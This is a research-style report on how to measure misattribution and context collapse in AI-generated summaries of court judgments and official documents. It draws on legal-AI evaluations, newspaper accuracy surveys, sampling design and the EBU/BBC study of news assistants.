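# Measuring misattribution and lost context in AI summaries of legal and official documents

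## What counts as misattribution and lost context in a legal summary

An AI summary of a legal document is a shorter account of a judgment, court filing, statute or government report, written by a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT). The summary can get every name and number right and still credit a sentence to the wrong person, or present an accusation as an established fact. Most public worry about these summaries is about nonexistent cases, wrong dates and made-up figures. Misattribution and lost context are hard to spot because nothing in the summary looks odd, so someone has to check the original to see who was speaking.

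A researcher must define these errors precisely before counting them. The method comes partly from computer science and partly from journalism research, where scholars have checked news stories with the people and records behind them since 1936. In this report, the *summarizer* is the AI system that writes the summary, and the *source document* is the text it summarizes.

### Why legal documents are hard to summarize

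Unlike a scientist writing a paper, a judge does not vouch for most of the sentences in a judgment. A judge deciding an appeal will typically recite what the plaintiff (the person suing) alleged, quote a witness or two, set out the trial judge's reasoning and each side's arguments, and only then reach a conclusion. Much of this material is written as plain statements of fact. A judge may write "the plaintiff alleges" once and then tell the plaintiff's story for six paragraphs without repeating the phrase. A sentence lifted from the fifth paragraph looks like the court's own account of events.

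Other judges may then add their opinions to the same document. The glossary in the U.S. Courts' *Grove City College v. Bell* defines a majority opinion as one that supports the court's judgment and has the votes of most of the judges hearing the case, and a concurring opinion as one that supports the same result for different reasons. A dissenting opinion usually explains why the majority is wrong. Justia's *Reading a Supreme Court Decision* cites Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which introduced a three-part framework for presidential power and became more influential than the majority opinion. A summary that credited the framework to "the Court" in that case would name the wrong author.

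The meaning of a statement in a court opinion depends as much on the stage of the case as on the speaker. An American civil case opens with a complaint, which the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss. A U.S. Courts guide to civil cases lists several grounds for dismissal, including that the complaint states no claim the law will enforce. To decide a request on that ground, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. So the judge may write "the agency hid the audit" in an opinion at this stage although nobody has proved it, whereas the same sentence written after a trial would be a finding.

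Lawyers also separate the holding from the rest of a court's own reasoning. The *holding* is the result together with the determinations necessary to reach it, and it binds lower courts. Everything else is *obiter dictum*, a side remark that does not bind them. Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* calls the distinction simple in the abstract and uses *Andrew v. White*, a January 2025 Supreme Court decision, to show how hard it can be to apply. Abramowicz and Stearns, in *Defining Dicta*, argue that lawyers probably assume they can recognize dicta on sight and that the definition is more complex than most recent scholarship suggests. If experts cannot agree whether a sentence is part of the holding, an evaluator cannot fairly mark a summarizer wrong for choosing one answer. Errors that confuse allegations with findings are the better place to start measuring, because that distinction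 is usually much clearer.

Official documents outside the courts pose similar problems. A statute's general rule may depend on a definition forty sections earlier. An inspector's report may include the agency's rebuttal beside the inspector's conclusions. A hearing transcript mixes senators' opinions with witnesses' testimony.

### An invented example and three definitions

The following passage is invented:

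> The complaint alleges that the agency "knowingly concealed" an audit of its inspection program. The court finds no evidence of concealment and enters judgment for the agency. Judge Reyes, dissenting, reads two of the agency's emails as evidence that officials hid the audit on purpose.

Suppose a summarizer reduces it to one line:

> The court said the agency "knowingly concealed" the audit.

The quoted words are exact, and the court, the agency and the audit are all in the passage. The summary would therefore pass both an automated search for the quotation in the source document and a check of names. But it attributes the phrase to the wrong speaker, since the phrase comes from whoever filed the complaint. It also gets the status wrong by presenting an accusation as a court's conclusion. Finally, it loses context by omitting the dissent and the court's actual finding, which went the other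 way.

"The court said" ordinarily means that the court adopted the claim, and this court rejected it. Someone might defend the summary because the court did recite the allegation, but few readers would take "said" in that sense.

The example contains all three of the ideas that a measurement needs.

*Misattribution* means crediting a statement, view, act or quotation to the wrong person or body, or dropping the credit so that the statement reads as fact.

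A statement's *legal status* is its role in the document: an allegation, an argument, testimony, a finding, a holding, a side remark or part of a dissent.

In a summary, *context collapse* is the loss of the surrounding words, limits or legal standing that determined what a passage meant. In research on social media, the term instead means the merging of separate audiences, as when a joke meant for friends reaches an employer.

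These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone. "The agency knowingly concealed the audit" is misattribution by omission because it leaves out who made the claim. "The complaint alleges that the agency 'knowingly concealed' an audit" correctly identifies the speaker and presents the claim as an allegation, but a summary that stops there loses context because it omits that the court found no evidence for the charge. A sound version would be "The complaint accused the agency of having 'knowingly concealed' an audit, but the court found no evidence of concealment, and one judge dissented."

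Most omissions from a summary do no harm. An omission becomes context collapse when a reader who saw only the summary would misunderstand the remaining words. Leaving out the court's finding would cause such a misunderstanding, but leaving out Judge Reyes's name would not.

### The same errors in real systems

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT (with GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM in July and August 2025. They gave the tools up to 300 documents about the American dispute over banning TikTok, nearly half of them legal documents, and asked the kinds of questions a reporter would ask. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. Typically, a tool presented someone's opinion as fact, which Hagar and colleagues call *attribution drift*. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became an uncontested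 statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" without identifying who saw it that way. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. One person coded all the responses and the sample is small, so the study is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports mistakes closer to the invented example. It put over 200 legal questions to commercial research tools between March and May 2024, in versions that are now out of date. Westlaw's AI tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant. In another answer, the tool reported that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognized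 a federal statute as unconstitutional, when the appeals court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. In a nearly pure case of context collapse, Lexis+ AI, a competing product, described a Missouri law against camping on state land using wording from *Byrd v. State*, which it cited, but didn't mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that decision.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a more recent test, asked models to judge summaries instead of writing them. Researchers at Seoul National University and the company KT gave 13 models Korean court decisions and other legal texts, along with statements about them, some deliberately faulty, and asked whether each statement was true. The researchers say a summary of a judgment must keep the statutes and precedents the court applied, its factual findings, and the reasoning that led to the holding. In one source document, Korea's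 Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. A Korean model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary saying that the Supreme Court had upheld that reasoning. The researchers classify this error as hallucination, but it is also a misattribution, because it attributes the appeal court's view to the Supreme Court. The example is weak evidence of how well the model understands courts, because A.X 3.1 Light scored about 0.33 on most of the risks tested, roughly what a model would get on an evenly split true-or-false test by giving the same answer every time.

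Even strong models struggled to detect omissions. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary of the same ruling that gave the right outcome but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court and the evidence on capacity. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.933 out of 1 at judging statements with invented content but only 0.533 at judging those with missing material. These scores cover four legal tasks, including summarization, and measure how well a model judges text, not how well it writes summaries. Still, they suggest that a model used as a checker would miss lost context far more often than fabrication.

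### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is *faithful* when it reports what the source document contains, with speaker, status and limits intact, whether or not the reported claims are true. "The complaint alleges that the agency 'knowingly concealed' an audit" would be faithful even if the allegation were false. If a whistleblower proved next year that officials did hide the audit, a summary that presented the allegation as the court's finding would still be unfaithful, because the court did not say so.

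Magesh and colleagues mostly measured whether answers were true, because lawyers use research tools to find out what the law is. They scored each answer for correctness and, if it was correct, checked whether its citations supported it. They give the example of an answer stating that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage and citing *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement was correct when they wrote, but *Miranda* is about police questioning and does not support it.

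Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current abortion law, relying on a real decision that described *Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer misstated the law, though it might have been acceptable as a report of what the older decision contained.

Faithfulness is the more workable standard for summaries of a given document, because a checker can settle most questions by reading the document, without investigating whether the agency actually hid anything. However, even a perfect faithfulness score does not show that a judgment is still good law or that its findings were right. Anyone who needs to know those things has to check them separately.

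### Who relies on these summaries

Both journalists and the public use AI for summaries. In a 2026 survey by the public relations firm Cision, which Press Gazette published, 41% of journalists used AI to transcribe or summarize interviews and audio, and 43% used it for research and fact-checking. Among people who told the Reuters Institute why they use chatbots for news, 36% said they wanted summaries of complicated stories, which are themselves accounts of original sources.

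Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that lawyers have adopted AI faster than courts, but that federal judges are trying it for tasks that include drafting procedural histories. A procedural history records who asked for what and which court ruled how, so it is unusually prone to misattribution. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of American federal judges. More than 60% of the 112 respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 31.8% reported uses in a category that covers reviewing, searching, summarizing and analyzing material. Only 22.3% of the judges contacted replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

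Britain's Home Office uses a language model to summarize asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. In the 2024 pilots, specialists read every summary first and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). That figure does not separate misattribution from other faults. The summaries also carried no references to the transcript, so officials who doubted a line had to search the transcript for its source. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Alex Norris said that the tool had become operational on 27 April 2026 and that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing critical of the tool, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.487 on omissions in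 *TriBench-Ko*, though on Korean legal material and a different task.

### The steps of a measurement

The method starts from accuracy surveys in journalism research, in which people named in a story mark its errors. The researcher then chooses source documents, draws a sample and decides what to count. The unit is usually the *statement*, the smallest piece of a summary that can be right or wrong by itself. The scheme for classifying errors has to be fine enough to distinguish a wrong speaker from a wrong legal status. Quotations need a separate check, because a false attribution is easy to miss when the wording is exact.

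Human *raters*, who judge summaries against the source document under written rules, then apply the scheme, and the researcher measures how far they agree. Because expert time is expensive, the researcher may want to give part of the work to an *automated checker*, a program that judges whether the source document supports each statement, but must first test it against the human raters. The researcher also has to weigh errors by the harm they do, because confusing a concurrence with a majority opinion is rarely as harmful as turning an acquittal into a conviction. Only after these steps can the researcher compare the summaries with human reporters' stories about the same documents to see whether both contain the same kinds of errors.

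## How newspaper accuracy surveys worked and what carries over

In 1936, Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota ran the first systematic study of newspaper accuracy. He wanted evidence on the common complaint that "the newspaper is always wrong" (Porlezza, *Accuracy in Journalism*, 2019). He mailed 1,000 items clipped from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them and asked them to look for mistakes. They found errors in 46% and complained most often about meaning, ahead of wrong names and titles.

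This kind of study is called a *source-verified survey*. To journalists, a *source* is a person who supplies information, not a document. Much of the difficulty in adapting the method is deciding what should replace that person.

### The survey step by step

Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest survey in 2005, using data he had gathered with the journalism scholar Philip Meyer. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) describes the procedure. For each newspaper, researchers clipped every bylined, locally produced story in the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had a set number, usually 400. They left out sports, columns, reviews and editorials. They took every eligible story in order, so nobody could favor the ones that looked wrong.

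Next they chose one source from each story, the first person mentioned who had witnessed or taken part in the event. They found addresses through web searches, phone calls and emails but mailed nothing until they had collected all the stories, since reporters who heard about the check might have become more careful. A researcher testing AI summaries should likewise collect every summary before showing anyone the results, because the vendor can change its product in the middle of a test.

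Each source then received the story and a questionnaire with a checklist of possible errors. By the early 1980s the usual checklist had 14 items, according to *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982). Nine concerned details such as names, ages, titles, addresses and dates. The other five were omissions, underemphasis, overemphasis, misquotes and faulty headlines.

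Researchers followed up with people who didn't respond to the first request. Maier's team sent an email invitation, a reminder postcard and up to three questionnaires. The researchers then usually calculated the percentage of returned stories in which the source had marked at least one error. They generally accepted the source's judgment about what was wrong. Slate notes that Maier's later study of newspaper corrections assumed the sources were right about the facts.

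The surveys were necessary because people rarely report errors unprompted. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier says that only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the errors they found. Some thought a correction would do little good, and others feared that the paper would retaliate. Newspapers published corrections for 23 of 1,220 stories that sources had marked as factually wrong. Complaints are probably an even worse guide to errors in AI summaries, because a person named in a news story knows what happened, whereas someone who reads a summary instead of a judgment usually doesn't know what the judgment says.

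### Factual and subjective errors

Fred Berry's 1967 study of three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area separated two kinds of complaint. A *factual error* is a wrong detail that someone can check, such as a date or a job title. A *subjective error* is something technically correct but misleading. The sources Berry surveyed found one or both kinds of error in 54% of 270 stories.

A case from Tillinghast's 1980 survey of two San Jose newspapers shows why the second category matters for legal documents. One source, a judge, had granted an injunction that forced a city to drop its ban on certain fireworks. The judge agreed that the newspaper story's facts and quotations were correct, but objected that it made the judge seem insensitive to the fire hazard. The judge explained that the ruling rested solely on the issues before the court. Angry letters, phone calls and face-to-face confrontations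 followed the story. This is an example of context collapse, because the story reported the decision without the limits on what the court was deciding, and readers drew the wrong conclusion about it.

Quotation errors are hard to classify as either factual or subjective. Berry counted misquotes as factual errors. Tillinghast did too at first, but he explains in *Newspaper Errors* (1982) that he moved them to the subjective group after reading the complaints, because most were about judgment. Maier's questionnaire listed "misquoted" as a factual error and "quotes distorted" as a subjective one.

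Maier's survey covered 14 American newspapers and 4,800 stories. Sources returned 3,287 of them, or 68%, and found some error in about 61% of those. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) compare these results with a survey they ran in both countries from May to December 2008. Percentages below the second row are shares of the returned stories.

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
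|---|---|---|---|
| Stories sent | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stories returned | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Any factual error | 48.2% | 60% | 51.9% |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 26.5% | not given |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 26.6% | not given |
| Numbers wrong | 12.9% | 12.4% | not given |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 8.0% | not given |
| Any subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% | not given |
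| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | 28.0% | not given |
| Story sensationalized | 18.3% | 21.0% | not given |

Among the American stories, 48% had a factual error, 46.5% had a subjective error and 61% had at least one of the two, so about a third had both. A researcher who checked only names, dates and figures would have caught many of the stories with subjective errors, but only because they also had factual errors, and would have missed the roughly one story in eight that had only subjective errors.

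A survey of television news found a larger gap between errors in details and problems with context. Researchers at Kent State University sent 100 people recordings of Cleveland television news stories in which they had appeared, and 85 replied. According to NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen*, only 2% said the station got a name wrong, but 34% said the story left out important information and 20% said it took their interview out of context.

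None of these figures measures how often newspapers credited words to the wrong person. The standard checklist had no category for that error, or for an allegation reported as a finding. A source who noticed either would probably have ticked "misquoted", "quotes distorted" or "essential information missing", which also covered words the reporter had merely trimmed or paraphrased badly. The surveys do show that quotation and omission are common problems in newspapers. But a study of legal summaries that reused the checklist could not separately count misattributions or allegations reported as findings.

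The totals also depend on what the researchers asked and what kind of story they sent. Sources in San Jose found errors in 40% of stories under ten inches long but in 63% of those over twenty inches. They found errors in 40% of police and court stories, compared with 58% of stories about government and nearly 63% of general news. Tillinghast speculates that reporters and sources share a clearer idea of what happened when the subject is narrow. The lower rate is encouraging for court reporting, but court stories often cover a single hearing or arrest, and a long appellate judgment is harder to condense.

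The same caution applies to the apparent decline in American newspapers' accuracy. Surveys found errors in 46% of stories in 1936 and 61% in 2005, but the later checklist covered more kinds of error, which may explain some of the rise.

### People who did not reply

Every percentage in these surveys covers only the stories whose recipients replied. Charnley mailed 1,000 stories, but his 46% is based on 591, according to a table from Maier's study that the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces. The other 409 recipients might have answered differently.

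Non-response matters because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Someone angry about a story has a reason to fill in the form, which would push the measured error rate up. But the rate would be too low if people who had found errors threw the form away because they had given up on the newspaper. Some sources told Maier that complaining was futile, which suggests that such people exist. Without some information about the people who didn't reply, a researcher can't tell which effect is larger.

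We can still calculate how far the missing replies could shift the results. If every American who failed to reply would have found no factual errors, the share of stories with a factual error would fall from 48% to 33%. If all of them would have found one, it would rise to about 65%. The same calculation gives a range of 30% to 80% for Switzerland and 8% to 93% for Italy. The extremes are unlikely, but the Italian range is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from the survey about Italian newspapers in general. Porlezza and colleagues call the Italian results exploratory for this reason.

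After only 5% of the sources in a Sicilian paper replied, the researchers tried to raise the Italian response rate by replacing another southern paper in the sample with a northern one. They also suspected that Italians were less inclined to answer an unfamiliar institution, or doubted that the study would change anything. In Switzerland, where the researchers could send 89% of the questionnaires by email, half the sources replied. Both European surveys used one reminder, compared with two in the United States.

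Even if every source had responded, the results would have been hard to interpret, because a source-verified survey measures the people who check the stories as well as the stories themselves. Porlezza and colleagues expected Italian papers to have the most errors, but Swiss papers came out worst. Yet Swiss sources rated their newspapers' credibility higher than American sources did, at 5.5 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the Swiss may be less willing to overlook a mistake. A difference of 12 percentage points between two countries might therefore come from the newspapers, the people checking them, or both.

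An evaluation of AI summaries can avoid most of this if trained raters check every summary in the sample. Some summaries may still be missing because the summarizer refused a document that describes violence, for example, or failed on a very long one. Dropping those cases without saying so would repeat the newspaper researchers' problem, though it is easier to prevent here because the researcher knows which documents are missing.

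### What one source can and cannot judge

The survey also asks one source to judge a story that may draw on several. Tillinghast examined which complaints reporters accepted. They almost always conceded a factual mistake when the information was about the source or had come from the source, such as a misspelled name, a wrong job title, or a loss of $2.5 million that the paper gave as $250,000. They disputed most complaints about information from elsewhere. Reporters have reasons to deny mistakes, so their agreement is an imperfect test, but the pattern fits the idea that people judge their own words and circumstances well and everything else less well.

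Sources also found errors more often in stories that relied on several sources (52%) than in stories that relied on one (42%). Some of the difference may be real, because a reporter who has to reconcile several accounts has more chances to make mistakes. Some of it probably comes from sources marking an opponent's view as an error. One minister, for example, complained that the newspaper had believed former members of his church over current ones.

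Other studies also found signs of personal interest in people's responses. William Blankenburg, who surveyed two West Coast dailies in the late 1960s, found that sources were less critical when they knew the reporter. The *Daily Iowan*, a student newspaper in Iowa City, once sent its local stories to the people mentioned in them and got more than 600 back. TIME's *the press call me mister* reports that readers did not mind slanted stories if the slant favored them.

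A source with a partial view of events may mark correct statements as wrong, which raises the error count, or miss mistakes about other people, which lowers it. Suppose a newspaper covers a trial and the survey goes to the prosecutor. She will notice if the story misquotes her, but she may not know that it has confused two defense witnesses, and the survey would then record the story as accurate. This is a serious weakness for studying misattribution, because crediting a statement to the wrong person involves at least two people and the survey goes to only one.

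Porlezza and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era*, nevertheless defend the method. They argue that if a researcher wants to check a huge number of articles, the main source of each is the person best placed to spot errors. This defense is reasonable for local news. If a reporter phones a shopkeeper about a robbery, for example, the shopkeeper is the only person the researcher can ask whether the story is right.

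### Comparing a story with a record

In 1979 Renate Kocher and Donald Shaw proposed an alternative called *record comparison*. The researcher compares the newspaper's account with an official record "stipulated in advance as a 'verifiable certainty'" (Kocher, quoted by Porlezza and colleagues). People with an interest in the story no longer decide whether it is wrong. Choosing the record beforehand also stops the researcher from searching for a document that supports a suspicion.

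Press coverage of Maier's own study contains two errors that can be found without contacting him, by checking the coverage against the study, which serves here as the record. A newspaper article of March 2006, which the European Journalism Observatory republished as *More errors in US newspapers* (2006), says that 61% of local newspaper reports and features contain factual inaccuracies. In the study, 61% is the share of stories with an error of any kind, and the share with a factual error is 48%. The American Journalism Review wrote that Maier and Meyer had asked some 4,800 sources cited in 400 stories. There were 4,800 stories, each with one source, and 400 was the usual quota for a single newspaper.

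The main objection to checking news stories against official records is that most news has no such record. Minutes may record a council vote, but not what the mayor said in the corridor afterwards. A study that checks only statements with a counterpart in an official document will cover votes, arrests and budgets but miss much of what reporters do. Porlezza and colleagues therefore doubt that the method improves much on Charnley's.

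That objection is much weaker when the summarized document is itself the record. A judgment should support every statement in its summary, so if a checker searches the judgment and finds no support for a statement, the checker can record it as unsupported. For a news story, the same search would not settle whether the statement had support.

Porlezza and Russ-Mohl raise a second objection, that official records can be dubious. Their example is President Bush's claim before the Iraq war that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. This is a grave problem for newspapers, since a reporter who repeats a false record misinforms the public. It matters less for faithfulness, which does not require the document's claims to be true. If a summary repeats a false claim without attributing it, the claim reads as the summary's own. Record comparison will catch the missing attribution, though it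 can't detect that the claim is false.

Kocher and Shaw's rule of fixing the record in advance covers three remaining difficulties, as long as "the record" means a particular text with clear boundaries. First, a summarizer may add that a higher court later reversed the decision, which could be true and useful but is not in the document. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether to count such additions as errors or to group them separately and check them against other sources. Second, courts revise their opinions after release, so the researcher must keep the exact text that the summarizer received. Third, some documents depend on others, so a summary of one section of a statute may look unsupported until the checker reads the definitions at the front of the act.

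### Who stands in for the source

A researcher adapting the survey to legal summaries could give the checklist to the document's author, someone named in it, or a lawyer in the case. Alternatively, a trained reader could check the summary against the document.

The closest match to Charnley's procedure would be to send the summary to the judge who wrote the opinion. An author notices lost qualifications that others might miss. One San Jose story said that officials would determine the length of an offender's term, but that the judge had "indicated it would be at least five years". The judge replied that a judge could only say what he hoped the sentence would be. If he made the original remark in an interview, he and the reporter may have been the only people who could establish what he had said. A written opinion would include the qualification in its text, so the author's memory adds much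 less.

It may even get in the way. Tillinghast warns that a source will judge a report by what he or she meant, even if the reporter wrote down exactly what the source said. This is a problem for court judgments, because lawyers and lower courts have to work from the published words. If a judge meant to limit a ruling to one type of contract but never wrote the limit down, a summary that omits it is faithful. An author may also misjudge summaries of sections that other people wrote. The judge who wrote for the majority might approve a careless account of the dissent, and a statute has no single author to ask. Few judges would probably agree to take part, which would bring back the Italian problem.

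A party to the case knows the events better than the judge does, and has more at stake. In the invented case about the concealed audit, the person who filed the complaint may still believe that the agency hid the audit, and may mark even the sound summary as misleading because it treats the court's finding as final. The agency may object to any mention of an accusation that it defeated. Both would be judging what happened or what is fair, but the researcher wanted to know what the judgment says.

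Parties are much better judges of their own words. The transcript of a Home Office asylum interview, for example, records what one person said. An applicant could tell at once that a summary had confused her brother's arrest with her own. She could also point out errors in the transcript itself, such as an interpreter's mistakes, which comparing the summary with the transcript would not reveal. The researcher would need to check her answers, since the decision on her claim may depend on the summary, but her complaints would show where to look.

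Lawyers in the case have read the file and can tell an allegation from a finding, but they also represent a client. A lawyer who lost may think a fair summary overemphasizes the winning argument, and newspaper sources also complained of overemphasis by reporters. One remedy is to ask lawyers on both sides separately. If both mark the same sentence, it is very likely wrong, because they have opposite reasons to object. If only one side objects, someone has to check the document. This would suit a small study of important cases, but it would be slow and expensive for hundreds of summaries, and busy lawyers may reply no more often than newspaper sources did.

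Checking a summary against the original document avoids many of these problems. It doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey, the document covers every speaker in the case, and a second researcher can repeat the comparison years later. A reader who finds "the court said" in the summary can turn to the passage and see that the words come from the complaint. This is usually enough to identify misattribution and mistaken legal status, provided the reader knows how judgments work.

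The text is much less useful for judging what a summary should have included. "Essential information missing" was the most common subjective error in both the American and the Swiss surveys, and the sources could report it because they had a view about what was essential. An 80-page judgment contains thousands of details that a summary must leave out, and it doesn't list the few that the summary must keep. A checker who works only from the text can confirm that the summary omits a detail, but not that anyone needed it.

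The researcher therefore has to write that list, and should do so before seeing any summaries. One starting point is the *TriBench-Ko* rule that a summary must keep the law, findings and reasoning. For a study of context collapse, the list should also include at least the outcome of any allegation the summary mentions and any limit the court placed on its own ruling. The people whom record comparison left out could help with this step. A researcher could give a few lawyers from each side the document without a summary and ask which omissions would mislead a reader. The researcher would turn their answers into a checklist, then use the document's text to judge whether each summary met it.

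## Choosing documents, drawing a sample and counting errors

The choice of documents can change an error rate as much as the choice of summarizer. A tool that summarizes short, unanimous rulings well may fail on a 90-page judgment with two dissents, and a study of only short rulings would miss the problem.

Researchers first need to define the population, which is the full set of documents the result should describe, such as every judgment one court published in 2026. They can then draw documents from that set at random, or take every eligible one in order, as Maier's team did with newspaper stories. If they pick cases from memory, they will mostly pick famous ones, which a language model has probably learned about from many other texts.

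### Which documents to include

Document type matters because some documents have far more speakers than others. A complaint is almost entirely one party's account, so a summarizer can attribute most of it correctly by writing "the complaint alleges" throughout. A judgment or a hearing transcript gives it many more chances to misattribute a statement. If a study mixes document types, its average error rate will depend on how many of each it includes. On a small budget, it is better to study one type properly than to take five documents of every type.

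Longer newspaper stories contained more errors in the San Jose survey, and the same may be true of summaries of longer documents. But long judgments also tend to have more parties, witnesses and judges. To separate the effect of length from the effect of having more speakers, the researcher should record the number of pages and speakers in each document, and include some long documents with few speakers.

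Split decisions are a good test of attribution because they contain rival accounts of the same case, but they may be scarce. If one judgment in ten has a dissent, a random sample of 100 judgments would include only about ten split decisions. The researcher could instead draw 100 split decisions and 100 unanimous ones, then weight each group's result by its share of the court's judgments. If 30% of the summaries of split decisions and 10% of the others contained a misattribution, the unweighted average would be 20%, but the rate for the court's whole output would be 12%, because nine-tenths of its judgments are unanimous.

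Researchers can keep a model's memory of a case from affecting its summary by choosing judgments published after its training data ends and turning off web search. With an older case, the model may draw on textbooks and news stories from its training as well as the judgment itself. Its memory could hide a failure to read the document, or it could cause an error. For example, because Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* is so influential, a summarizer might credit its framework to the Court even though the document clearly labels it as his.

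Some documents also contain a summary that the tool could copy. The U.S. Supreme Court, for example, publishes most of its opinions with a syllabus, a summary prepared by its staff. Researchers should remove the syllabus if they are testing how well a tool reads opinions, but should probably leave it in if they are studying what the public receives, since people will upload the file as they found it.

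The researcher also has to choose whether to test summaries of one document at a time or of many at once. Hagar and colleagues gave their tools up to 300 documents, which is closer to how a reporter works on a big story. But with many documents, a summary can attribute a statement to the wrong document as well as the wrong speaker, and a checker may have to search the whole collection to show that nothing supports a sentence. Single documents are the better place to start because they take less work to check and the results are easier to interpret.

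### Prompts and repeated runs

Many people probably type something like "summarize this judgment". A careful user might add "name the speaker for every claim and say whether the court accepted it". If a study runs both prompts on the same documents, it can measure what ordinary users get, what the tool can do with help, and how many errors a user could prevent by adding those instructions.

Extra guidance doesn't always help models. Researchers at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organization, tested models on questions about UK government services. When they gave the models example answers to follow, the models wrote less and became less accurate.

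A language model generates text partly at random, so even an identical prompt will produce different summaries. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and manually annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an October 2026 news story apparently about the same report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. One of Full Fact's five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were accurate, but Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

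A single run can make a tool look better or worse than it usually is on a particular document, but repeated runs take rater time that could go to more documents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the benefit of repeats for a simple case where answers are scored right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score (how much it would vary from sample to sample) by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the sample.

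If raters can check 240 summaries, then in Miller's simple case, 60 documents with four summaries each would give twice the variance of 240 documents with one summary each. Using more documents is therefore better if every summary takes equally long to check. In practice, a rater who has just read an 80-page judgment can check a second summary of it much faster than the first, so two or three summaries per document may be sensible. Treating these summaries as separate documents would be a mistake, because summaries of the same judgment share its difficulties. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent.

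Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, can remove variation in its answers, but Miller advises against this unless the study is about the lower setting. At the lowest setting, a model that normally gives a wrong one-word answer 40% of the time might never give it, while one that normally gives it 60% of the time might always do so. The answers would then no longer show what users see.

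### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) shows how these choices work in a large study. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity.

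The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and the EBU did not pick them to force mistakes. The broadcasters added only a request to use their own news stories where possible. They started a new chat for each question and saved the text and links from each answer. Finland's Yle took part in two languages, which made 23 sets of up to 2,760 answers in total. That works out at one answer per question from each assistant in each set, so the study could not measure how much an assistant's answers varied between runs.

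A group of 271 journalists rated 2,709 of these answers, along with 353 answers to optional local questions, without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for inaccuracies, sourcing problems, opinion presented as fact, editorializing and missing context. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked the evidence for every significant problem.

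Significant issues appeared in 45% of the core answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The item closest to attribution drift was whether an answer clearly distinguished opinion from fact. On that item, 176 answers (6.5%) had a significant issue, according to the published counts.

These rates come from news questions, so they can't be used as error rates for legal summaries. The assistants had to find their own sources on the web, and the 31% includes answers that gave no direct sources, a fault that has no equivalent when the user supplies the document. Gemini also raised the average substantially, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined. The results are more than a year old, and the EBU noted that several of the products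 had changed by the time it published them.

The EBU seems not to have published a later round. It said in an October 2025 press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television still gave the October 2025 figures in a July 2026 story about the EBU's campaign on AI, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*.

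The company Forum AI ran a separate test, with more than 3,100 news questions for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), but just under 36% of all the election answers contained a factual error. Forum AI and the EBU counted different things, so the gap between this 90% and the EBU's 45% does not show that chatbots had become twice as bad.

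### Errors per statement and errors per summary

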